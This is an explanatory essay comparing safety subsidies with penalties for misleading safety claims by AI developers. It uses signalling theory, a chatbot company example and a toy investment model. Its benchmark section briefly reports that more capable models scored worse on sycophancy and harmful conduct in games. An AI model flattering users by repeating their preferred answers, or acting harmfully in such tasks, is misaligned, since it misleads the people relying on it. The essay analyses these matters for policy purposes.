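# Subsidies versus penalties for AI developers' safety investment

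## The choice between paying for safety and punishing false claims

Safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time that an AI developer puts into making harm from its systems less likely or less severe. It covers work such as testing a model before release, training it to refuse dangerous requests and monitoring for misuse. A government can encourage this work with a safety subsidy, which is public or third-party money that lowers a developer's cost of safety work, whether as a grant, a tax credit or cheaper computing power. It can also punish developers, for example for making misleading statements about safety. Both approaches are difficult because outsiders can rarely see how much safety work a developer has done, so a government may pay for tests that nobody ran or impose fines based on a guess.

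A company of a dozen people that is about to release a mental-health support chatbot might consider three options. It could evaluate the chatbot before release, by having simulated users with signs of suicidal thinking talk to it and qualified people judge the replies, and then publish the results. It could skip the evaluation but publish a page describing a thorough one, or skip it and publish nothing. A hospital considering the chatbot would see much the same page in the first two cases. Publishing the false page is a form of safety-washing, which means leading others to believe that a product or company is safer, or more committed to safety, than it is. Funding the real evaluation and penalizing the false page affect different parts of the company's decision, and which works better depends a good deal on why the company was going to skip the evaluation.

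### Why a developer spends too little

The company pays the full cost of the evaluation but keeps only part of the benefit. Suppose the evaluation costs $20,000 and prevents $100,000 of expected harm. The company would have borne $10,000 of that harm through refunds, lost customers and legal bills. Running the evaluation therefore leaves society as a whole $80,000 better off but the company $10,000 worse off. Economists call the $90,000 of harm that would have fallen on others an external cost.

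The general form comes from the economist Bengt Holmström's model of a team, which *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) restates. Each member chooses an effort e at a private cost c(e) and receives only a share α of what the team produces. The member stops adding effort when α times the extra output equals the extra private cost. Because α is below 1, the member stops before the full extra output equals that cost. For a developer, effort is safety work, and output is harm avoided.

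An AI provider can be underpaid for safety work even when everyone who benefits from it is a paying customer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a provider that sells access to one language model to several competing firms. The provider's safety training benefits all of them, but because each firm bargains over its fee separately, the provider receives only part of the value. As a group, the firms would be willing to pay for more safety than they get. Competition generally pushes the firms' own safety spending above the level that would maximise the industry's profit, but this is only weakly reassuring because industry profit leaves out harm to users. The model also covers only lesser errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and assumes that the competing firms have identical costs.

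The shares are smaller for catastrophic risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models several leading labs that each bear only part of the danger their own speed adds, which Gan calls the "hazard externality", and that also fear losing to a rival. In the calibrated scenario, three racing labs get through a period of rapid progress in 18 months, while a common rule would extend it to 69 months. At the racing speed, one more month of delay would lower the cumulative hazard (the monthly risk of catastrophe, added up over the period) by 8.3 percentage points. Impatience and the hazard externality can explain why a lab would refuse a month of delay only if that month lowered the hazard by less than 0.75 points. Gan attributes the rest to the contest for first place. The size of that remainder should be treated with some caution, because Gan sets the strength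 of the contest at whatever value makes the labs race at the assumed speed. The model also holds safety effort fixed, so it applies to safety work only to the extent that the work takes time, as it does for the chatbot company, where a two-month evaluation gives competitors two months of customers.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose how fast to develop when a disaster would end both firms' profits. If the risk is high enough, racing at full speed is no longer an equilibrium (a state in which neither firm gains by changing course alone), and mutual restraint holds without government intervention. Restraint is harder to sustain if the firms can hide new capabilities until they deploy them, because a firm that cheats can then build a larger lead before its rival responds.

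### What outsiders cannot see

Outsiders may be unable to see a firm's type or its actions. A firm's type is a lasting feature, such as its cost of safety work or its concern about harm. Suppose clinicians founded one chatbot company and would test the product whatever the law required, while a competitor has no clinical staff and would test only under pressure. A hospital that meets both sales teams cannot tell which company is which. Economists call this problem adverse selection, and it leads a funder to pick the wrong company. Hidden actions cause a second problem, moral hazard, in which even the right company may take the money and do little. For example, it might accept a grant for 2,000 test conversations, run 50, and write them up in general terms.

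Little of this is visible even at the largest developers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), policymakers have limited access to information about how developers test and monitor their systems, and no standardised external audits check whether developers follow their own published safety frameworks. In July 2026, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation. The reviewers relied largely on public documents and what the companies chose to disclose, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). Five companies completed the institute's survey. Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond, and readers of the grades cannot tell whether these companies did little safety work or were just unwilling to answer a survey. A company of a dozen people attracts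 far less scrutiny than any of these.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

The hospital can't find out whether a company is careful just by asking. A statement that is as easy to make when it is false as when it is true is cheap talk, and a buyer has no reason to believe it. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, argues that a developer's statements of ethical commitment can signal its intentions only if they reliably accompany ethical conduct. She suggests judging any signal by its "fakeability", meaning how hard it is to send without doing what it stands for. A web page about testing is very easy to fake. If careful and careless companies all publish one, the result is a pooling outcome, in which different types of firm send the same signal and the hospital can't tell them apart. In a separating outcome, they send different signals, so the hospital can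 choose a careful company.

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when education can separate more productive job applicants from less productive ones. In the example, an employer cannot tell which applicants are worth 1 to the business and which are worth 2. Applicants can acquire education, which does not make them more productive. Each unit costs the less productive applicant 1 and the more productive applicant 1/2, counting effort as well as money. Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least t units and 1 to everybody else. The less productive applicant gets no education if 1 > 2 − t, and the more productive applicant gets t units if 2 − t/2 > 1. Both conditions hold for any t between 1 and 2. At t = 1.5, the less productive applicant would end up with 0.5 by studying and 1 by not studying, while the more productive applicant would end up with 1.25 by studying and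 1 by not studying. Only the more productive applicant therefore studies, as the employer assumed.

A signal separates better from worse only if it costs the better ones less, which Spence calls the critical assumption. If it costs everyone the same, everyone makes the same choice. Even when separation works, it can leave the more productive applicants worse off. In Spence's example, with equal numbers of each kind, an employer that paid everyone the average would pay 1.5, more than the 1.25 that a productive applicant keeps after paying for the education. Unlike the education in that example, a safety evaluation can find faults that the developer then repairs, so some of the money spent on it makes the system safer.

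The argument can fail when the careful company is short of money. Suppose the careful chatbot company has to borrow at a high rate and hire outside testers, so that each unit of evaluation costs it 1.5, while the careless but wealthier competitor still pays 1. The careful company would then take part only if t were below 2/3, and the competitor would stay out only if t were above 1, so no threshold separates them. A funder can lower the cost of the honest signal with a conditional subsidy, which it pays only after someone has verified a stated safety practice or level. Penalties for false statements instead make the dishonest signal more expensive.

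Signals can also draw their cost from what happens later. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it fails to make good on them. It distinguishes four mechanisms:

- tying hands, such as a public commitment to test a model;
- sunk costs, which the sender meets at the outset, such as building facilities for testing;
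- instalment costs, which come due over time, such as continuing verification of a system;
- reducible costs, which the sender pays up front but can recover in part, such as investment in models whose workings people can interpret.

A public promise to test commits a company only if the company would lose something by breaking it. A little-known company with few repeat customers may not lose much from a damaged reputation, so a legal penalty would have to be the deterrent.

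### Two kinds of penalty

A claim penalty is a fine or other sanction for a misleading statement about safety, whether or not harm followed. A conduct penalty is a sanction for unsafe development or an accident, whatever the developer said. A company can face both penalties for the same product, but it has to do different things to avoid each one.

| What the company does | Conditional subsidy | Claim penalty | Conduct penalty |
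|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the evaluation and reports it accurately | Pays out after verification | Does not apply | May still apply after an accident, if the law ignores care taken |
| Skips it and publishes a false page | Pays nothing if verification works | Applies | Applies if the law requires testing, or after an accident |
| Skips it and publishes nothing | Pays nothing | Does not apply | Applies if the law requires testing, or after an accident |

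The bottom row matters most. A company that fears a claim penalty can escape it by deleting the page, without running a single test.

Much of the formal work on penalties for AI developers deals with conduct rather than false claims. Tsoy compares subsidies with fines for accidents and finds that either can raise safety investment, though fines reduce firms' profits and subsidies use public money. In *Both eyes open* (2023), regulators catch unsafe companies with some probability and force them to develop more slowly. The sanction in both models is independent of what the company has said about its safety. Applying such results to penalties for false claims therefore requires a further argument about what a company says and who believes it.

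Both kinds of penalty deter through their expected size. In *Crime and Punishment* (first published in 1968), Becker (1974) assumes that people commit an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from the alternatives. Raising either the probability of conviction, p, or the punishment, f, makes the offence less attractive. For someone indifferent to risk, only the product pf matters, so a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine deters as much as a 50 percent chance of a $200,000 fine, because the expected penalty is $100,000 in both cases. Detection costs the state money, while a larger fine costs it almost nothing, so the cheapest policy for such offenders would be to catch very few and punish them very hard. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a stronger effect than the punishment, but this evidence is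 about felons and may not transfer to companies.

For a small developer, multiplying the fine by the chance of detection becomes misleading at lower fines, because the expected penalty depends on what the company would actually pay. If the chatbot company has $50,000 and no prospect of more, a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine amounts to an expected loss of $5,000, and even certain detection would raise it only to $50,000.

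### "Cannot pay" and "would rather not pay"

A resource-constrained developer is one that cannot pay for adequate safety work from its own cash or borrowing, even when the work would pay for itself. The most obvious shortage is cash. In Gan's model, serving customers, improving the AI and doing safety research all use the same chips, so computing power can also be short. Developers may also lack skilled people, such as clinicians who can recognise a dangerous reply, and a grant cannot supply them quickly.

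Running a ready-made test often costs too little to be a good reason for skipping it. *VERA-MH* (2026) presents an evaluation for the kind of chatbot in the example and estimates its computing cost at about $220 per provider. *Context-Aware Pre-Deployment Evaluation of AI Systems* (2026) reports that checking six models for use by Nigerian financial firms cost less than $2.50 and showed that one model wrongly flagged 81.8 percent of legitimate bank messages. Broader tests of expensive models cost more. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) put the cost of one demanding benchmark at $1,265 on GPT-4.5 and $9 on DeepSeek-R1, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that a software-engineering benchmark had come to cost thousands of dollars for some models, a burden for small academic groups. None of these figures includes the salaries of the people who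 design the tests and read the results, or the cost of fixing the problems found and launching late.

The company is unable to pay, rather than unwilling, if it would do the safety work with borrowed money. Suppose a full safety programme costs $200,000 and the company has $50,000. If the programme would win hospital contracts worth an extra $300,000, the company would want to go ahead and would need only a $150,000 loan. A fine would make the shortage worse. If the programme would bring in only $100,000, the company would decline even if it had the money. A funder would then have to grant it more than $100,000, or a regulator would have to threaten it with an expected loss of more than $100,000 for skipping the work.

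A firm can also spend extra money on speed instead of safety. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide scarce resources between the two in a race to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across a wide range of mental work. In their model, giving each firm more resources always shortens the race, but whether it raises or lowers the risk of disaster depends on the number of competitors. Extra resources may improve safety in markets with few firms, according to the University of Chicago's account, *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. That result concerns resources a firm can spend as it likes, which is one reason to tie a subsidy to verified safety work.

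Rosenstock notes that even well-intentioned developers may be unable to afford better practice in a competitive market. A funder would like to identify those developers and leave the merely reluctant ones to the regulator. But a company that would rather not pay has an incentive to claim that it can't, and the funder can't tell from its accounts what it would have done with a loan. Inability to pay is therefore another hidden type that cheap talk can't reliably reveal.

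## What counts as a misleading safety claim

A fine for the chatbot company's false page would be easy to justify, because the company described tests it never ran. Many disputed safety claims are less clear. Punishing honest mistakes and changes of plan gives careful companies a reason to publish less, but if a regulator punishes only literal falsehoods, careless companies can mislead customers with true statements.

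### A definition for a penalty

Writers on AI use "safety-washing" in several senses. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use it for presenting improvements in AI capabilities as progress on safety. *Safety Washing*, which proposes an audit rubric for language models, applies it to evaluations that systematically make models look safer than they are, which can happen without anyone intending to mislead. Biddle, Nelson and Olugbade (2025), in *How Can We Know if You are Serious?*, define the related term "ethics washing" as signalling a commitment to ethics without sufficiently acting on it. They leave out intentions because outsiders can observe only behaviour.

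A company could fit any of these descriptions without deserving a fine. For a claim penalty, safety-washing needs five elements:

- The company says or shows something about the safety of its product or about its own safety work.
- The people it addresses would reasonably conclude that a particular fact is true now.
- The fact is not true.
- The fact matters to a decision, such as whether a hospital buys the product.
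- The company knew that the fact was not true, or would have found out by making an ordinary check.

The test is what people would conclude from a claim, so careful wording does not excuse a false suggestion. The test also requires fault, which the definition used by Biddle and colleagues does not. Critics can reasonably accuse a company of ethics washing based on its behaviour alone, but fining it for a mistake nobody could have noticed would do little to improve its conduct. A regulator can often judge fault from test logs, emails and budgets without guessing at anyone's motives.

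Suppose the chatbot company's page says that clinicians reviewed 2,000 test conversations, but a software fault had saved the same 200 conversations ten times. The statement is false, but if the company didn't know, it is an honest error. It becomes safety-washing only if the company skipped an obvious check or left the page up after someone pointed out the fault.

A broken promise is different because it concerns the future. The company might promise that clinicians will review every new version, then run out of money six months later. Nothing it published was false at the time. But a company that makes a promise also implies that it intends to keep it and has some means of doing so. If the company had already dismissed its clinicians, the promise was misleading from the start. This distinction protects poorly funded developers, which are more likely than wealthy ones to make a sincere promise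 and then find they can't pay for it.

The company might instead announce that clinicians will review only major new versions from now on. A hospital that reads the announcement knows what it is getting and can complain or leave. The company has misled nobody about its current practice, though it would if it kept the old policy on its sales page.

True statements can also mislead. Suppose clinicians did review 2,000 conversations and judged that the chatbot had handled 600 of them dangerously, but the company publishes only the number reviewed. A hospital would probably assume the chatbot had passed, so this meets the definition. Rosenstock explains such cases with the philosopher Paul Grice's observation that listeners expect a speaker to give as much information as the conversation needs. A developer can exploit this by advertising a good result on one measure and leaving out poor results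 on related ones. Rosenstock adds that people usually regard this as normal business rather than deception, so a regulator that punished every flattering omission would have to fine many advertisers. The regulator could limit the offence to omitting facts that would reverse the customer's conclusion, as the 600 dangerous conversations probably would.

### Two pledges by leading developers

In July 2023, OpenAI announced a team to work on "superalignment", its name for keeping AI systems much smarter than people under human control. It said it would dedicate 20 percent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled for computing power. Fortune reported the same month, citing people familiar with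 the team, that the team had never received the promised share and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests.

The pledge's wording makes a breach harder to prove than it first appears. Suppose OpenAI had secured 100 units of computing power by July 2023. It would then have owed 20 units by July 2027, or about 4 in the first ten months if spread evenly. A team that had received 1 unit by May 2024 would have been well behind, but the company could still have said it would catch up. The pledge also fixed the amount, because it covered only computing power secured "to date". If OpenAI's total later grew to 1,000 units, the promised 20 would be only 2 percent of it. Many people probably remember a promise of a fifth of OpenAI's computing power.

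Failing to deliver the 20 units would be a broken promise, but that alone would not be fair grounds for a claim penalty. OpenAI could fairly face one if internal records showed that it had no plan to set the computing power aside when it made the announcement, or if it later said it was keeping the pledge when it was not. Leike's remarks and Fortune's anonymous sources are evidence of what the team received, but much weaker evidence of what OpenAI's leaders intended in July 2023.

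Anthropic openly dropped a pledge when version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy, first published in 2023, describes the safeguards Anthropic will apply as its models become more capable, and it had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that, under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

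The penalty for misleading safety claims should not apply to Anthropic's decision to drop its pledge to pause. Anthropic published the new policy, so customers could find out what it now promised, and dropping the pledge does not show that Anthropic had broken it while it was in force. A company in this position would commit the offence if it kept citing the old pledge to customers, or if it had never meant to pause when it made the pledge.

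People who relied on the pledge may still have lost something. An employee may have chosen Anthropic over a competitor because of it, and a legislator may have thought regulation less urgent. Fining companies for withdrawing pledges would protect these people, but it would also give companies a good reason never to make any. A narrower remedy would require each pledge to state how long it lasts and how much notice the company will give before changing it. A company that ignored its notice period would then have misled people about a checkable fact.

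### Safety scores that rise with capability

A developer can publish an accurate safety score and still give a false impression of how much safety work it did. Ren and colleagues looked for this problem in benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare models. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general capability, such as mathematics and medical questions, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of tests on which the models differ most. The capability score of model i is (Bw)ᵢ, where B is the table of scaled scores and w is the list of weights. This score captured 70.8 percent of the variation between the models.

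The researchers then compared the models' capability ranking with their ranking on each safety benchmark. They used Spearman correlation, which is 100 percent if the two rankings are the same, zero if they have no tendency to agree, and −100 percent if one reverses the other. On every safety benchmark, a higher score means safer behaviour.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
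|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving replies that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. ETHICS and TruthfulQA therefore ranked the models much as another capability test would have. The more capable models did worse on sycophancy, so greater capability alone would not have improved their sycophancy scores.

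Ren and colleagues criticise Google DeepMind for reporting one such score as a safety result. The score came from a version of BBQ, a test of social bias, in which each question contains enough information to settle the answer. Scores on this version had a 76.8 percent correlation with capability. BBQ's creators included it as a comparison for the ambiguous questions that test for bias.

Whether it would be fair to penalize a developer over such a score depends on what the developer claims about it. "Our new model repeats fewer misconceptions" may be true even if the whole improvement came from building a larger model, and users benefit either way. "Our investment in safety made the model more truthful" is a claim about the cause, and it would be false if the same model scored just as well without the safety training. The developer could test this by running the benchmark before and after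 that training. A correlation across 26 models cannot show what caused one model's improvement, but it does give funders a reason not to pay developers for points on TruthfulQA, because a wealthy developer could collect the money for a larger model it was going to build anyway.

Later work has found that the choice of score matters as much as the choice of benchmark. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran four safety benchmarks on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. In one of them, R-Judge, a model reads records of what an AI agent did and judges whether each was unsafe. The average of a model's accuracy on safe records and its accuracy on unsafe records correlated at 0.71 with its score on a test of general knowledge. Its accuracy on safe records alone correlated at only 0.16.

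On R-Judge, a model can also outscore some others without making any judgement. The benchmark's main score, F1, combines precision (the share of "unsafe" verdicts that are correct) with recall (the share of unsafe records that the model catches). About 52.7 percent of the records are unsafe, so a model that always answers "unsafe" has a precision of 0.527 and a recall of 1. Its F1 is 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.690, which is higher than that of five of the 21 models tested. A developer could also report only the benchmark that suits it. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, scored best of 18 models at not carrying out harmful tasks and worst at recognising safe records. Neither result is wrong, because the benchmarks measure different behaviour, but a customer who saw only one would get a poor idea of the model.

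Safety work can still show up in test results. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, found that safety training had reduced vulnerability substantially more than growth in general capability would predict.

A score can also measure safety work properly but be a poor guide to harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 79 percent relied mainly or entirely on pass-or-fail rates. For each type of request, they suggest multiplying the share that a model fails to refuse by how often users make such requests, though this still leaves out how badly anyone was hurt. Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those for hateful or toxic content. These rates look similar, but hateful requests were more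 common in a collection of real conversations. The calculation gives about 11 unrefused requests per million for self-harm and 69 per million for hateful content.

### What a low score for keeping promises shows

In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary safety commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored all 16 using information public by the end of 2024. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outside experts attack its model to find faults. A company received a point if its own public documents showed it had met the indicator, and zero otherwise. Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion.

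The companies scored an average of 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety association, averaged 74 percent, and the other ten companies averaged 41 percent.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 23 percent in the study's results but 17 percent in its abstract. Palantir's three points in the detailed table account for the difference, since 11 of the 48 available points is 23 percent and 8 of 48 is 17 percent.

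A low score means that the researchers found little public evidence, but the company may still have done the work. Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons not to describe its defences against theft. Some of the companies also did little model development, so they had few weights to protect. A small company might do the work but lack the staff to write it up, which could explain part of the gap between the Forum's members and the rest. A zero can therefore justify a request for evidence, but not a claim penalty. A company that answered the request with a false account would have committed the offence.

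High scores also need careful interpretation. Companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, but those without models that generate sound or images received the points automatically. The eight companies with such models averaged 84 percent. The researchers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against those steps. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

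The companies' own accounts of how they kept the commitments are a better test of the definition. Salesforce cited its bug bounty programme, which rewards outsiders for reporting security flaws, but did not say whether the programme covered its AI systems. A regulator could check this by asking for the programme's rules. Meta said that it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but Wang, Huang and colleagues counted only information that a company shared beyond what it published. The White House had not said which reading was right, so a fine for Meta's claim would be hard to defend.

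### Signals that are hard to fake

A careful company wants to offer evidence that a careless one could not easily produce. Rosenstock describes some signals as easier to fake than others, using animals as examples. Some gazelles leap high when they see a predator, which shows that they would be hard to catch, because a weak gazelle cannot leap that high. Poisonous frogs warn predators with bright colours, but harmless frogs can have the same colours. A full set of test conversations, with the names of the outside clinicians who judged them, is harder to fake than a web page about a company's values, just as the gazelle's leap is harder to fake than the frog's colours.

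Even a real safety team can be mostly for show. In March 2019, Google announced an outside council to advise it on its principles for AI. The council's unpaid members would meet four times a year, and Google's developers were free to ignore their recommendations. Google dissolved the council nine days later after criticism of its membership. Biddle and colleagues argue that an ethics office has real power only if it helps the organisation deal with uncertainty, would be hard to replace and is central to the organisation's work. An outsider could ask for an example of a product launch that the safety team had delayed or changed, which a team without power would find harder to provide than a list of its members.

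CSET's *Decoding Intentions* describes four kinds of costly signal, which differ in how well they expose a careless company. The pledges by OpenAI and Anthropic tied their hands only loosely, because both companies mainly risked their reputations and could keep selling their products. Sunk costs show that a company had money to spend, but a rich and careless company can build a testing laboratory and ignore its results.

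Instalment costs are harder to fake when the money goes to repeated checks. CSET's examples include tools that track how chips in data centres are used. A monthly record of chip use could have shown, long before the superalignment team's leaders left, how much computing power the team was getting. Reducible costs, such as investment in interpretable models, are more ambiguous. The developer may recover part of the money because faults become cheaper to find, so a company with no special concern for safety might make the same investment.

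These differences matter for a developer that is short of money. The chatbot company with $50,000 can't build a laboratory, but it may be able to pay an outside clinician $1,000 a month to check a sample of conversations. Rosenstock also describes a model she developed with Cailin O'Connor, in which players repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or cheat and can apologise after cheating. Apologies that lowered the apologiser's payoff or were hard to fake helped cooperation develop, but only if the same players met often enough. The chatbot company has few repeat customers, so it may not meet that condition.

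Rewards can make a good signal less reliable. Rosenstock cites a British colonial bounty on dead cobras, which encouraged people to breed the snakes. A grant for every 1,000 test conversations could similarly lead a company to run thousands of easy ones, in which no simulated user mentions suicide. The funder would have to specify what the conversations cover as well as their number.

### Vague claims and checkable facts

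A serious objection to penalties for misleading safety claims is that there is no agreed standard for adequate AI safety. A laboratory can measure a car's emissions, so a regulator can prove that a manufacturer's figure is false. But Ren and colleagues call AI safety "poorly defined and inconsistently measured", and benchmark results since then have conflicted, which supports their view. If a developer calls its model "safe", a regulator has to choose a standard before it can show that the model falls short. The developer can then point to a different benchmark on which the model did well.

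Rosenstock makes a related point about weights and measures. A customer can easily catch a trader who sells 2 kilograms of rice as 5 kilograms. The trader has a better chance of getting away with a slightly small "bushel" because that term is vaguer, and "safe" is an even vaguer term.

The objection is strong against broad claims but much weaker against narrow ones. A regulator can check factual claims such as "clinicians reviewed 2,000 conversations", "six people work full time on safety" and "we ran this test on the version we released" against test logs, payroll records and version histories, without deciding how much safety is enough. The same distinction applies to environmental claims, where "eco-friendly" is about as hard to disprove as "safe".

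Outsiders often can't make these comparisons themselves. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* examined Anthropic's report on its tests of two 2026 models and found that outsiders could not independently reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, partly because some depended on Anthropic's internal testing systems and proprietary methods. This isn't evidence that the results were false, but a penalty for false results would need an auditor or regulator with access to the company's systems.

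Proving a narrow fact also doesn't establish what many people want to know. Brundage argues in *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* that developers, governments and competitors would all benefit if a developer could demonstrate that its system was not a significant danger to third parties. Proof that clinicians reviewed 2,000 of a chatbot's conversations is some evidence that the chatbot meets this standard, but it is far from a demonstration.

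Penalties for false factual claims may also push companies toward vague ones. A careless company that fears a fine for inventing a number can instead write "we take safety seriously," which a regulator couldn't easily prove false. A hospital buying an AI system would therefore do well to ask every seller how many conversations it tested and who judged them. A vague reply is a warning sign if careful companies give specific answers, but the hospital learns very little from it if they can't afford the tests either.

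## When a developer invests, pretends or stays silent

The small model in this section illustrates when a fine or a subsidy is enough to make a developer do real safety work. It is not a published result, and its numbers are not estimates. It covers one developer at a time, while published models such as *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) and *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) include competitors.

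Like the chatbot company, the developer can invest in safety work, pretend to have done it or stay silent. Its choice depends on six quantities:

- R, the reward for being believed safe, such as extra hospital contracts;
- C, the cost of real safety work;
- k, the cost of making a false claim, such as writing up tests that nobody ran;
- p, the chance that a regulator detects a false claim;
- F, the fine for a false claim;
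- s, a subsidy that the developer receives only for real work.

Investing yields R − C + s, pretending yields R − k − pF, and silence yields 0. R counts only what being believed adds, so a silent developer may still earn money from customers who don't ask about safety. For now, suppose that a developer always pays its fine in full and keeps R even if caught pretending, and that the regulator never fines an honest developer.

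### Three conditions for investing

Investing is at least as good as pretending if R − C + s ≥ R − k − pF. R is on both sides and cancels, which leaves the first condition:

C − s ≤ k + pF

Investing is at least as good as silence if R − C + s ≥ 0, which gives the second:

C − s ≤ R

The developer must also pay for the work before the reward arrives. If "cash" includes whatever it can borrow, the third condition is:

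C ≤ cash + any subsidy paid in advance

In the first condition, the subsidy and the expected penalty substitute for each other one for one, so if p is 0.25, raising the fine by 4 has the same effect as raising the subsidy by 1. The fine doesn't appear in the other two conditions. It makes pretending less attractive, but it doesn't make safety work more profitable than silence or pay for the work.

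The reward, R, does not appear in the first condition. Suppose a health service announces that it will favour chatbots whose makers have evaluated them. R rises by the same amount for honest and false claims. The announcement may lead silent developers to start claiming that their chatbots are safe, but it gives them no reason to prefer testing to pretending.

### Three developers

Let R = 10, k = 1 and F = 20, in units of $10,000, and let p = 0.25. The expected penalty is then 5, and pretending yields 4. Firm A can do the work for 4 and has enough cash. Firm B would need 9 but has only 5, the same $50,000 as the chatbot company. Firm C has plenty of cash, but the work would cost it 13. A developer that is indifferent between investing and another option invests.

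| Policy | Developer | Investing | Pretending | Silence | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F = 20, no subsidy | A | 6 | 4 | 0 | Invests |
| F = 20, no subsidy | B | 1, but cannot afford it | 4 | 0 | Pretends |
| F = 20, no subsidy | C | −3 | 4 | 0 | Pretends |
| F = 40, no subsidy | A | 6 | −1 | 0 | Invests |
| F = 40, no subsidy | B | 1, but cannot afford it | −1 | 0 | Stays silent |
| F = 40, no subsidy | C | −3 | −1 | 0 | Stays silent |
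| F = 20, 4 in advance for real work | B | 5 | 4 | 0 | Invests |
| F = 20, 4 afterwards for real work | B | 5, but cannot afford it | 4 | 0 | Pretends |
| F = 20, 4 in advance for an unchecked claim | B | 5 | 8 | 0 | Pretends |
| F = 40, 3 for real work | C | 0 | −1 | 0 | Invests |

Firm B lacks both a motive to invest and the money. Doubling the fine gives it a motive, because the work is now worth 1 to it, more than either alternative. But the work costs 9 and Firm B has only 5, so it takes down its false page and tests nothing. A fine of 400 would have the same result. At the original fine, a subsidy of 3 would make investing as attractive as pretending, but Firm B needs 4 in advance to cover the shortfall.

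Firm C could pay for the work but would lose money on it. At the original fine, a funder would have to offer it a subsidy of 7 to make investing as good as pretending. Doubling the fine reduces the required subsidy to 3. A higher fine would not reduce it further, because Firm C can always stay silent instead.

If the funder pays for unchecked claims, the subsidy adds the same amount to the returns from investing and pretending, so it cancels out of the first condition. It can also lead a silent firm to start lying. Firm C stays silent when the fine is 40, but with an unchecked payment of 4 it would pretend, because pretending would return 3 and investing only 1.

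### Payment before or after the work

A funder that pays in advance can't check the work before paying. If Firm B could take the 4 and pretend anyway, pretending would yield 8. Even if the regulator recovered the money from every pretender it caught, pretending would yield 7, still more than the 5 from investing. The table therefore assumes that the advance can be spent only on the work. The funder could arrange this by paying the outside clinicians directly, or by releasing small instalments as test logs arrive.

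A randomised trial in the Indian state of Punjab suggests that the timing of a payment can matter a lot. In *Money (Not) to Burn*, Jack, Jayachandran and colleagues (2025) tested payments to farmers for clearing their fields without burning crop residue. The standard contract paid farmers after someone had verified that they had not burned. Other farmers received part of the money unconditionally in advance. According to NBER's *Paying Indian Farmers Not to Burn Agricultural Residue*, the share of farmers who did not burn was 11.5 percentage points higher with part payment in advance than in a control group. With payment only afterwards, it was 0.8 points higher, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The advance worked better even though, as Jack and colleagues point out, those contracts offered a smaller reward for complying.

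Cash may not be the whole explanation. VoxDev's *Reducing air pollution* says later payment might fail because farmers lack the money to rent equipment or because they don't trust that the payment will come. A developer could have the same doubt about a new agency that has never judged an evaluation. If Firm C faces a fine of 40 and thinks it has only an even chance of being paid, the funder has to promise it 6 instead of 3, even though Firm C has plenty of cash.

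The trial is good evidence that people who have to spend money first may ignore a reward that comes later, but weaker evidence that unconditional advances would work for AI developers. An inspector can tell whether a field has burned far more easily than whether a safety evaluation was thorough, so a developer might find it easier to keep the advance, do little and still claim the rest.

### Silence as a response to a fine

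When the larger fine stops Firm B from claiming tests it never ran, hospitals are no longer misled into buying its chatbot, and some may choose Firm A's instead. Firm B's chatbot stays the same for the people who still use it.

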